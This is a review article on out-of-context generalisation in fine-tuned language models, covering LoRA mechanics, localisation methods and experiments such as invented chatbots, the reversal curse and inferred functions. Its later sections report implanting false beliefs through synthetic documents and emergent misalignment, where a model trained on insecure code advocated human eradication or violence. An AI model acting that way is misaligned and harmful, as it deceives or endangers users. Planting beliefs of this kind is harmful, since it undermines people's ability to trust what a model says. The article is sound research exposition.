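# Out-of-context generalisation in fine-tuned language models and its mechanistic explanations

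## What out-of-context generalisation is and what fine-tuning changes

Out-of-context generalisation occurs when a language model uses information from its training that is not in its prompt, in situations unlike the training examples. Researchers usually study it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on documents that gave only distances and compass directions between known cities and cities with code names such as "City 50337". None of the documents identified the cities behind the code names. When the researchers later asked for a city's real name, with no distances in the prompt, the models answered correctly (Paris, for City 50337) 56% of the time on average.

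When the same distances are in the prompt, the inference seems much more ordinary, because the evidence is part of the input and the model can write out its steps. Yet GPT-3.5 did worse this way than after fine-tuning. Treutlein and colleagues placed up to 200 of the training documents before the question and allowed no written reasoning, and the model essentially failed the city task. They infer that training had probably already built the answer into the weights, so that the fine-tuned model doesn't need to recall the distances and work out the city when asked. The comparison is only suggestive, because they did not try to optimise the prompts, and GPT-4 did better with prompts in early trials.

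### The definition and its limits

Many papers call this kind of generalisation out-of-context reasoning when it takes a real inference. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines it as a model reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text the model is working from. His example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model reasons out of context if it names Camilo José Cela straight away, and in context if it first writes "Taylor Swift was born in 1989".

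Evans allows that the reasoning may happen in the forward pass, the single run through the network that produces the next token, and he assumes this for the Nobel question. He also allows that part of it may happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to fit many separate data points. In the first case, the weights would hold separate facts that the network combines when someone asks a question, while in the second they would already hold the conclusion. A correct answer looks the same in both cases, which is a good reason to look inside the model.

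The definition is not settled. Evans includes long arithmetic done without intermediate steps, even though every number is in the prompt. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) gave an earlier definition, under which a training document must affect the model's output on a prompt, and seeing how the document and prompt are related must take a sophisticated understanding of both. They did not rigorously define "sophisticated" and conceded that nearly all reasoning by language models qualifies to some degree. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) defines the term more simply, as recalling facts from training that are absent from the context.

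Memorisation is a harder problem than wording. Evans says that "often we do not know for sure" whether a model reasoned or repeated an answer it had seen, and that researchers look for questions whose answers are unlikely to have been memorised. Using invented facts is a stricter safeguard. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models on facts about fictional people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the individual facts and could usually name the city where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer without doing so.

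The same models succeeded when both facts had appeared in one training document, or when one of the two came from pre-training, so that failure doesn't refute out-of-context reasoning. For example, a model trained on the fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues conclude that testing with invented facts removes false successes but can produce false failures, since nobody trains frontier models that way. The city experiment resembles the case where one fact came from pre-training, because the model learns the link between "City 50337" and Paris during fine-tuning but already has the other facts about Paris.

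### Statements, examples and conduct

These experiments use three broad kinds of training data. The first consists of statements about the world or about the model. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked the models for Pangolin's reply to a question about the weather. The prompt did not mention German and no training example showed Pangolin replying to anyone, so a model that replied in German was acting on the description it had seen in training.

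Other datasets consist of examples that share an unstated rule, such as distances to City 50337 or inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. Learning this rule helps during training, because a model that has correctly inferred the city's location will predict the next distance better.

The third kind of data shows narrow behaviour that suggests a character. Models fine-tuned on insecure code or risky financial advice can become harmful on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* describes how training on nineteenth-century bird names made a model act as if it lived in the nineteenth century. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses "persona generalization" for any case where fine-tuning in one domain changes behaviour in others. These results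 are odder than the city example because the data alone do not explain why the change spreads. A model that wrote insecure code and otherwise stayed the same would fit the training set just as well.

These categories can overlap. For example, Evans lists a model that learned to pick risky financial options from data that never used the word "risk", and afterwards described itself as "risk-loving". The preference for risk is both an unstated rule in the data and a character trait.

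### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers (12,288 of them in the largest GPT-3). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its own result back. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update at one position as

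h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention heads add, and f(l) is what its MLP adds. Since layers only ever add, information stays in the stream until a later layer writes something that cancels it.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares the current token's "query" vector with the "key" vectors at that position and every earlier one, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It takes a weighted sum of the "value" vectors from those positions, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from and what it copies are separable. Fine-tuning could therefore change one without changing the other.

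The MLP, or feed-forward block, processes each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that this design lets components pass information across layers and positions only through the residual stream. For the last token of a question about City 50337 to yield "Paris", some attention head has to bring information there from the position of the city's name.

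At the end of the network, the unembedding (or output) matrix turns the last position's vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Each score roughly measures how well the final vector lines up with that token's direction in the matrix. Adding a fixed vector to the residual stream late in the network therefore directly raises the scores of some tokens relative to others, in addition to any effect it has through the layers in between.

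### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning keeps this architecture and changes the weights in its matrices. In full fine-tuning, training repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to make the training text more probable, so the result is a complete new set of weights.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, moves far fewer numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix W and train two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer computes with

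W + (α/r)BA

in place of W. If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r is a small number that the researcher picks, and α is a constant that scales the update. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the old behaviour. For a square matrix 12,288 wide, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 1 adjusts 24,576.

An adapter can change only the weight matrix it is attached to. Hu and colleagues adapted attention matrices and froze the MLPs, while Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, adapted the MLPs and froze attention. Both choices are valid, but each limits where fine-tuning can make changes. A study with adapters only in the MLPs therefore cannot show whether fine-tuning would have mainly changed attention if attention had also been trainable.

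It is also unclear how far results from LoRA carry over to full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, adds "intruder dimensions" to weight matrices, which are strong new directions unlike any in the original matrix. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning (training on rewards instead of example answers) and found that the total weight change with LoRA was about a seventh of that with full fine-tuning. LoRA also left the embedding and output matrices unchanged, while full fine-tuning shifted both.

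The rank-1 case can be worked out by hand. With r = 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. For an input vector x, the adapter adds

αBAx = α b(a·x)

The dot product a·x is a single number, so the output the adapter adds always lies along b, and x affects only its size and sign. If a·x is 0.5 at one token and −3 at another, the adapter adds 0.5αb at the first and −3αb at the second. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) therefore uses a·x at each token as a measure of how strongly each adapter acts.

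A higher rank gives a sum of such terms, one for each column of B. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) describes each term in its sparse variant of LoRA as a conditional steering vector, where a row of A sets the condition and a column of B gives the direction. In ordinary LoRA above rank 1, the individual columns have no fixed meaning, because replacing B and A with BM⁻¹ and MA leaves their product unchanged for any invertible matrix M. At rank 1, M is a nonzero number, so it can change the length and sign of b but not the line along which b lies. Training a high-rank adapter may not use its full rank. Wang and colleagues found that the vectors a rank-64 adapter added lay almost along one line.

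"Along b" refers to the output of the adapted matrix, which may not be the residual stream. The attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix write directly to the stream, so a rank-1 adapter on either one adds a fixed direction to it. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) puts rank-1 adapters on an earlier MLP matrix and states that the input affects only the size of what they write. But in the paper's own formula, the MLP multiplies b, entry by entry, by a gate that also depends on x, so the direction that reaches the stream can change somewhat from token to token.

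### Four meanings of "stored"

When researchers report that a fine-tuned behaviour is stored in certain layers, they may mean any of four things, each tested by a different kind of experiment. In the table, the base model is the model just before fine-tuning.

| What "stored here" may mean | Experiment that tests it |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning changed these weights | Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's |
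| Changing these weights suffices for the behaviour | Put only these changes into the base model, or train only these weights |
| The behaviour needs the change in these weights | Reset them to their base values in the fine-tuned model |
| The behaviour passes through these activations | Overwrite them with activations saved from another run |

The two experiments in the second row test slightly different things. Weight grafting, which copies fine-tuned weights into the base model, tests the changes that an ordinary training run made. Training only some weights shows that they can produce the behaviour when the rest are frozen, but an unrestricted run might have produced it by changing other weights.

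We learn the least about function from measuring which weights changed. In the runs that *What Broke & Why* examined, no weight moved by more than 1% of the typical spread of the base weights, under either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The changes were spread out, with no obvious centre.

Removing parts of an update is more informative. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) took a model fine-tuned to play a text game and kept its LoRA update in only some components. Over 60 test games, the model's play followed a certain rule in 90% of games with the whole update, 92% with only the MLP changes and 7% with only the attention changes. Keeping only the attention changes amounts to deleting the MLP changes, so the 7% result shows that the attention changes are not sufficient and that the MLP changes are necessary. Keeping only the early layers' changes gave 0%, the middle layers' 52% and the late layers'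 48%, so no single block of layers accounted for the whole effect.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that an activation can be sufficient for a model's answer without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another, for example between runs on the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying an activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run makes the model answer "Rome", that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. If copying the corresponding Louvre activation into the Colosseum run removes "Rome", the original activation was necessary. When two components can each produce the answer independently, either is sufficient but neither is necessary, so deleting them one at a time doesn't change the answer. When the model needs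 both components, each is necessary but not sufficient. Real models contain backup attention heads, which take over part of a job when another head fails.

So a single successful patch does not identify *the* mechanism, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating it as if it did. Masiak and colleagues use a stricter standard. They accept a set of adapter components as responsible for a behaviour only if deleting the set reduces the behaviour to exactly zero on held-out prompts, and keeping only that set preserves the behaviour to within two standard errors.

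Even careful patching reveals little about weights. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that overwriting an activation also erases everything earlier layers had put into it, so the experimenter cannot tell whether a component retrieved a fact or passed it along. Grafting avoids this problem by changing the model's weights instead of overwriting its activations. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) introduced a form of grafting in which a mask assigns each weight a 1 or a 0. The grafted model uses the fine-tuned value where the mask is 1 and the base value elsewhere. This tests whether the selected weights are sufficient for the fine-tuned behaviour, and flipping the mask tests whether they are necessary.

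Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether finding the layers where activations carry a fact helps in choosing which weights to edit. They used 652 facts that the model GPT-J had learned in pre-training. To locate each fact, they scrambled the subject of a sentence and restored activations layer by layer to see which layers brought the right answer back, a method called activation patching. They then edited the MLP weights at various layers to overwrite the same fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the patching results raised that only to 94.8%, so the layers where patching located a fact gave almost no guidance on which weights to change. This result may not carry over to fine-tuning, because the study tested pre-training facts in a 2021 model, and forcing in a new answer is not the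 same as undoing a fine-tune.

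## Experiments that train on statements and test behaviour

For *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots. Among them were Pangolin, which answers in German; Aardvark, which gives the international calling code of any country the user names; Raccoon, which replies with the antonym of an adjective; Albatross, which gets every answer wrong; and Quokka, which always replies "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on one sentence about each chatbot, copied 300 times, and then asked it 100 questions per chatbot. Each prompt included the chatbot's name but no description of its task.

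This failed. After fine-tuning, GPT-3 did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before. Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their automatic grading.

Accuracy rose to 17% when the model was trained on 300 ChatGPT-written paraphrases of each description (for example, "Want German? Talk to Pangolin") instead of identical copies. The researchers also added three chatbots whose descriptions came with examples of the behaviour, so that the model could learn that descriptions predict behaviour. These examples did not help without paraphrases. With both, the largest GPT-3 model reached 37%, and the three smaller ones scored 10%, 14% and 29% in order of size.

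Scores varied widely between tasks. The largest GPT-3 gave Quokka's fixed reply every time and got about 70% of the antonyms and 60% of the calling codes right, but it scored zero on answering in German. In a test that should have been harder, the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant", and the description of Pangolin and the fact that the company Latent had made it were in separate training documents. With one prompt format, GPT-3 models answered most of the Pangolin questions in German, but they almost always failed the other tasks in this test, and the best average for any model was 9%. Scores that depend this much on the task and the prompt are weak evidence of the models' general capability. Still, it is hard to see how a model could reply in German as Latent's assistant without using both documents.

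Even the smallest GPT-3 model could recite the descriptions when asked, so the information was in the weights. The small models mostly failed at acting on it.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a weak tendency to act on a description. Berglund and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the same kind of descriptions, to write film reviews as Pangolin. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with up to 1 point for a positive review and 10 points for writing in German. After 500 updates, the model wrote in German 88% of the time. A control model, whose training data had left out Pangolin, never learned to reply in German. Presumably the description made German replies just likely enough to occur occasionally, so the reward could reinforce them.

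### Learning which sources to rely on

Berglund and colleagues imitated the conflicting claims in real training data by training GPT-3 on texts from two fictional outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, that described each chatbot differently. Other training texts supported one outlet's description or the other's for some of the chatbots. When asked about chatbots for which it had seen only the two conflicting descriptions, GPT-3 gave TechNews's version 98% of the time if the other texts had always supported TechNews, and 92% of the time if three-quarters of them had. This experiment tested only whether the model repeated the more reliable outlet's description. Early attempts to test whether it would act on that description were inconclusive.

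Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's past reliability affects what a model later learns from it. They fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages. The first stage contained definitions that linked a nonsense name to a famous person (for example, "xyz is Cleopatra"), along with separate questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two random strings, and the answers always fitted the person named if it was the first string and never did if it was the second.

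The second stage contained only definitions of new names. When later asked about these names, the model gave answers that agreed with the definitions with the reliable string more often than with the other definitions. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, because there were no answers to predict and the model fitted both kinds of definition equally well. The first stage had therefore changed how the model learned from new text. The effect was small but statistically clear over 20 runs. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

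The model might do this by storing each fact with its source and checking the source when it answers a question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for signs of this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. While the model answered a question about xyz, the probes could not identify which string had introduced xyz, so such a check seems unlikely.

Their other explanation is that learning a definition with the reliable string also moves the model towards the right answers to questions about the same name. Each training text pushes the weights in some direction, called its gradient. The researchers found that a definition's gradient was more like the gradients of those questions when the definition carried the reliable string. If the explanation is correct, part of the generalisation happens during the weight update. The researchers don't regard the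 matter as settled, and one result fits the explanation badly. When they asked the model directly which person a new name stood for, definitions with a string it had never seen worked better than those with the reliable string.

A side experiment skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" in place of the random strings. The "is" statements had more effect than the "is not" statements on questions about who xyz was, but not on questions about attributes such as xyz's country. So a model can apparently learn the association between two names in a sentence while partly missing the "not". *Negation Neglect* (2026) is about this kind of failure to learn negations in training text.

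### Beliefs implanted with synthetic documents

By 2025, researchers could use synthetic document fine-tuning to get models to act on false statements far more reliably than GPT-3 had acted on chatbot descriptions. In this method, one language model writes thousands of news articles, papers and textbook pages as if a false claim were true, and researchers fine-tune another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. For each claim, they mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F).

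The researchers then gave the model tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. They asked it to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and left out unclear cases. Except on the most absurd claims, the fine-tuned models usually programmed and planned as if the claim were true.

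Writing the claim into the system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation, also did well on these tasks. But when the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, the prompted model often dropped the claim, while the fine-tuned one rarely did. Fine-tuned models also mostly kept to the claim through four turns of argument with Claude, and sometimes tried to persuade Claude of it. Letting a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for longer made almost no difference. The researchers also told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. It dropped the claim when told to scrutinise its answers, which suggests that the fine-tuned models were doing more than pretending.

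Implausible claims took hold less firmly. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The likelihood that the base model assigned to a false claim before training predicted fairly well how firmly the claim would take hold (r² was near 0.6 on most tests), so prior knowledge evidently competes with the fine-tuning.

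Varied documents matter here for much the same reason as paraphrases did for GPT-3. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied only the number of different prompts used to generate them. Paraphrases of a single description were enough for the model to give the false answer to direct questions, but they worked much less well when the model had to use the claim in another task. Repetition seems to teach a model to state a fact, but the model also needs training text that connects the fact to other things before it can use it elsewhere.

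The apparent authority of the documents made little difference, and results were about the same whether the claims were credited to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody. This seems to conflict with the findings of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, but their model had repeatedly seen one source proved wrong during fine-tuning. In the synthetic documents, every source agreed, so the training data contained no evidence that some were more reliable than others.

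### What small fine-tuning runs teach

Most fine-tuning uses much less text, and the results can be far worse. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) first trained versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro to write in ten tones, such as sarcastic or melancholic, and a judge matched the replies to the right tones 96.3% of the time. In a separate run, they trained the model on 259 Wikipedia articles about sport and weather in 2024, after its knowledge cutoff, and it answered only 11% of questions about the articles correctly. A typical question asked for the heat index in a particular Philippine town on a particular day.

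To find the cause, they fine-tuned nearly 700 models on controlled datasets and gave each one six kinds of test. They had expected that a model might learn about a character it should play more easily than about the outside world, but found no clear difference. So the gap between teaching a tone and teaching facts needs no special mechanism for self-description. (The character datasets all used role-play dialogues, so the comparison is narrower than it sounds.)

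Numbers were harder to learn than categories. A model would usually get the order of magnitude right but the figure wrong, for example by saying that a campaign with 578 donors had 912. Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of text per fact stayed the same. Question-and-answer pairs were among the best training formats and encyclopedia-style articles among the worst. Surprisingly, training on question-and-answer pairs beat training on articles even at filling gaps in articles. Zhao and colleagues had matched the amount of information in each format, so they have no simple explanation for this.

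The models could also often state a fact when asked but fail to apply it in a longer problem, even after training on similar problems. The researchers kept only problems that a model solved five times out of five with the facts in its prompt, so the problems themselves were not too hard.

Documents worked badly here but well for Slocum and colleagues, probably in large part because Slocum and colleagues used far more text. Zhao and colleagues used about 10,000 characters per fact, or perhaps 2,500 tokens. Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens per claim, and found that a false claim typically started to take hold only after 1 to 5 million. Their test was also easier to pass, because the judge only had to decide which of two versions an answer fitted, while an exam question that asks for an exact number requires that number.

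### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) report a failure to generalise. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The training data gave each test fact in only one order, though in 30 different wordings.

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
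| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

A model could score zero despite partial learning, so the researchers also checked the probabilities for the facts that began with the name. Given the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the dataset. Larger models had the same problem, and adding other facts in both orders to the training data did not help. Yet models easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt.

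Something similar seems to happen with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because so many facts are rare.

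The reversal curse probably arises because these models learn by predicting the next token. Training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but doesn't reward the model for producing A after B. Changing the training task helps. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) tested GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, and found about 80% accuracy on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. Golovneva and colleagues got much better reversal by training on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact.

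But such a model may have learned two separate facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two training methods that hide words and make the model restore them. The models could reverse a statement only if training had explicitly made them predict the name they later had to supply. There was little sign inside the models of a single representation that served both directions, and the measurements fitted two separate entries better.

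*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two names in a sentence often produces a different claim, so a fair test for reversal failure must also swap the relation, for example by replacing "parent of" with "child of". The celebrity test swaps both the names and the relation.

These results suggest that a fine-tuned fact works like a one-way link from a cue to what followed it in training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the same pattern. Their model learned more from the reliable source only if the famous person's name came last in the definition. A one-way link would also mean that an experiment that finds where a model produces B from A may not show where it would produce A from B.

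### Combining two facts without written steps

The experiment with Pangolin's maker was an early test of whether models can combine two facts. Balesni and colleagues ran a stricter test with fictional married couples. Their models had learned that Russ's spouse was Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, but could not name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing out the steps. The training data included answers to the combined question for 450 other couples, so lack of practice does not explain the failure. For the remaining 243 couples, Llama 3 8B assigned the correct city no higher probability than a city taken from another couple's answer.

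One possible reason is the order of the layers that store the two facts. A model runs through its layers once, in order, for each token. If the fact about Russ is in layer 20 and the fact about Hay is in layer 10, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if this were the only obstacle, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50%.

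Balesni and colleagues tested the idea by training the first facts only in Llama's early layers, up to layer 12 of 32, and the second facts only in layers 12 to 24. Accuracy stayed close to chance. Adding a training signal that pushed an activation in layer 10 to represent the missing person (Hay, in this example) also failed. So having the facts at suitable depths is not enough. Because the model learned the second fact from text containing the word "Hay", it may be able to look the fact up from that word but not from its own intermediate result. This explanation would fit the one-way links of the reversal curse, but the experiment does not establish it.

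Recent models do much better with facts from pre-training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones correctly. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7% right.

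The ability seems to appear late in training and to be fragile at first. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) pre-trained many models under controlled conditions and asked them two-step questions about birth years. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got about half of them right, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Neither study contradicts Balesni and colleagues, whose models failed only when both facts came from separate fine-tuning documents. Perhaps pre-training presents a fact in so many settings that the model can look it up from more than one kind of cue.

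### What behaviour leaves open

A good behavioural experiment can show that a model used a piece of information from training. In the film-review experiment, the two models' training data differed only in the documents about Pangolin, so those documents must be the reason one of them found the German bonus.

It is much harder to say what the model is doing when it uses the information. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model with an implanted belief may be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts, as the gravity example shows. Slocum and colleagues therefore also examined the model's activations. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classed the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But a probe trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths succeeded on most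 claims and missed only some of the most plausible. This does not show that the model disbelieves the claims the probe caught, because the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than normal web text does, and the probe may have detected that difference.

Behaviour is even weaker evidence of which weights changed. Slocum and colleagues normally trained rank-64 adapters. Rank-1 adapters implanted the beliefs much less strongly after one pass through the documents, but after ten passes they too implanted them strongly. Very different weight changes can therefore produce much the same answers.

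## Experiments that train on examples of an unstated rule or character

The documents about Pangolin stated that it answers in German. By contrast, when a model trained only on a function's outputs later defines the function, it gives a definition that no training document contained.

### Functions, cities and coins

The experiments in *Connecting the Dots* are the easiest of this kind to interpret because every question has a right answer. Treutlein and colleagues took 19 simple functions on integers, such as x + 14 or the remainder after dividing x by 2, and gave each a meaningless six-letter name such as "rkadzu". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 96,000 short Python programs. About half printed one function's output for a single input between −99 and 98, and the others combined functions, for example by adding two together.

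None of the programs defined the functions, but the models could write a correct Python definition for most of them. The models could also work backwards from an output to its input, even though training had always put the input first, which might be expected to cause the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models applied what they already knew about inverting functions. Models have no similar knowledge to apply to an arbitrary link between two invented names.

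A model could score well by giving a common function like x + 14 whatever the question, so the researchers checked how often models gave each definition when asked about a different function. A model that ignored the name and always gave one of the 19 definitions would be right 1 time in 19. The researchers also trained models on functions with constants of up to 1,000, which are rarer in pre-training text, and the models still did well on functions such as x + 883.

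However, the models struggled to define functions that both multiply and add. They beat the baseline by only 6% when they had to apply one learned function to the output of another, and by 20% when they had to add or subtract two. In a separate task, each training example used one of two unnamed functions, chosen at random, and showed three of its inputs and outputs. The models learned to predict these outputs almost perfectly, but they were only somewhat better than the baseline at picking the two functions from a list. A name probably helps by giving the model something to associate the rule with.

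The city experiment used five real cities, with about 5,000 training examples for each. Treutlein and colleagues added noise to the distances so that the models could not match them to figures remembered from pre-training. The known cities used in training were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one. The models could use the city they inferred. When asked to choose its typical food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. But they were worse at predicting distances to places less than 2,000 km away, which should be no harder for a model that has identified the city. The researchers think the models had trouble giving distances shorter than any in training. Whatever the cause, a model can infer something and still fail to use it in a closely related task.

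The models also drew on many examples rather than a few telling ones. In one test, a coin landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time, and distinguishing the two with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' estimates were not very accurate, but those trained on the 80% coin gave more probability to the answer "80%" than those trained on the 70% coin. This difference sorted 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models correctly by coin, so information from over a hundred separate examples must have accumulated in the weights.

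With training documents in its prompt, GPT-3.5 failed to identify cities from distances and failed on the coin task. On the two function tasks, it beat the baseline but did worse than after fine-tuning. Increasing the number of documents from 10 to 200 hardly helped. However, fine-tuning had used far more examples, up to 32,000 relevant ones in one task.

### Risky choices

In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues tested whether a model can also describe its own tendencies. They trained a "risk-loving" model on choices between options such as a guaranteed sum and a 50% chance of a larger one, with example answers that always took the gamble. In one test question, quoted in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they asked the model how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking".

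Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model whether it preferred risk or safety, how its fine-tuning had taught it to choose between lotteries, and where it stood on a scale from 0 (risk-averse) to 100 (risk-seeking). Every answer matched the training. They give no score for Gemma before fine-tuning, so the perfect result is weaker evidence than it appears. One indirect check shows that the questions alone don't produce risk-seeking answers. When they steered a model with vectors taken from training on insecure code, only about 10% of its answers to the risk questions counted as risk-seeking.

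The effect extends beyond gambling. Bozoukov and colleagues trained a Qwen model to write insecure code, and it described its code as insecure in 82% of its answers. They trained another model on a game in which it had to get the other player to say a secret word. When asked what it wanted the user to say, it gave answers that fitted the word 72% of the time for "ring" and 68% for "spring".

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* argues that such answers require a model to use privileged access to its own internals. That seems too strong for a one-word answer. Training on gambles might make words like "risk" more likely whenever lotteries come up, whether or not the question is about the model. The same paper describes a follow-up that offers better evidence. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the attributes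 of each option, and the model could then report those weights without seeing its own choices. An association with a single word probably couldn't supply several numbers.

### Insecure code

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Users in the examples asked for help with ordinary programming tasks, and the replies contained security holes without any warning. In some of its answers to unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model advocated human eradication or suggested violence as a way to make quick cash (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

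The rate depended heavily on the questions. As Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, it was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked because they brought out interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how the model behaves in general.

Two control datasets changed what the code implied about its author. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the educational version still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original, even though only the original had led to broad misalignment. Betley,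 Tan and colleagues hypothesised that unexplained security holes suggest malicious intent, while the teaching purpose gives the model an innocent explanation.

Later work found that training on the educational control data can also cause some misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on this data. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the prompts resembled the educational requests. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. The effect was almost absent in GPT-4o (0.3%).

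In a smaller model, insecure code no longer produced more misaligned answers than educational code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on both datasets and found 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers with insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% with educational code. The first training step did raise the probability of misaligned answers slightly more when the same code came without the educational explanation. But a first step on ordinary chat data raised it even more than one on insecure code, so this measure is a poor indicator of how harmful a dataset is.

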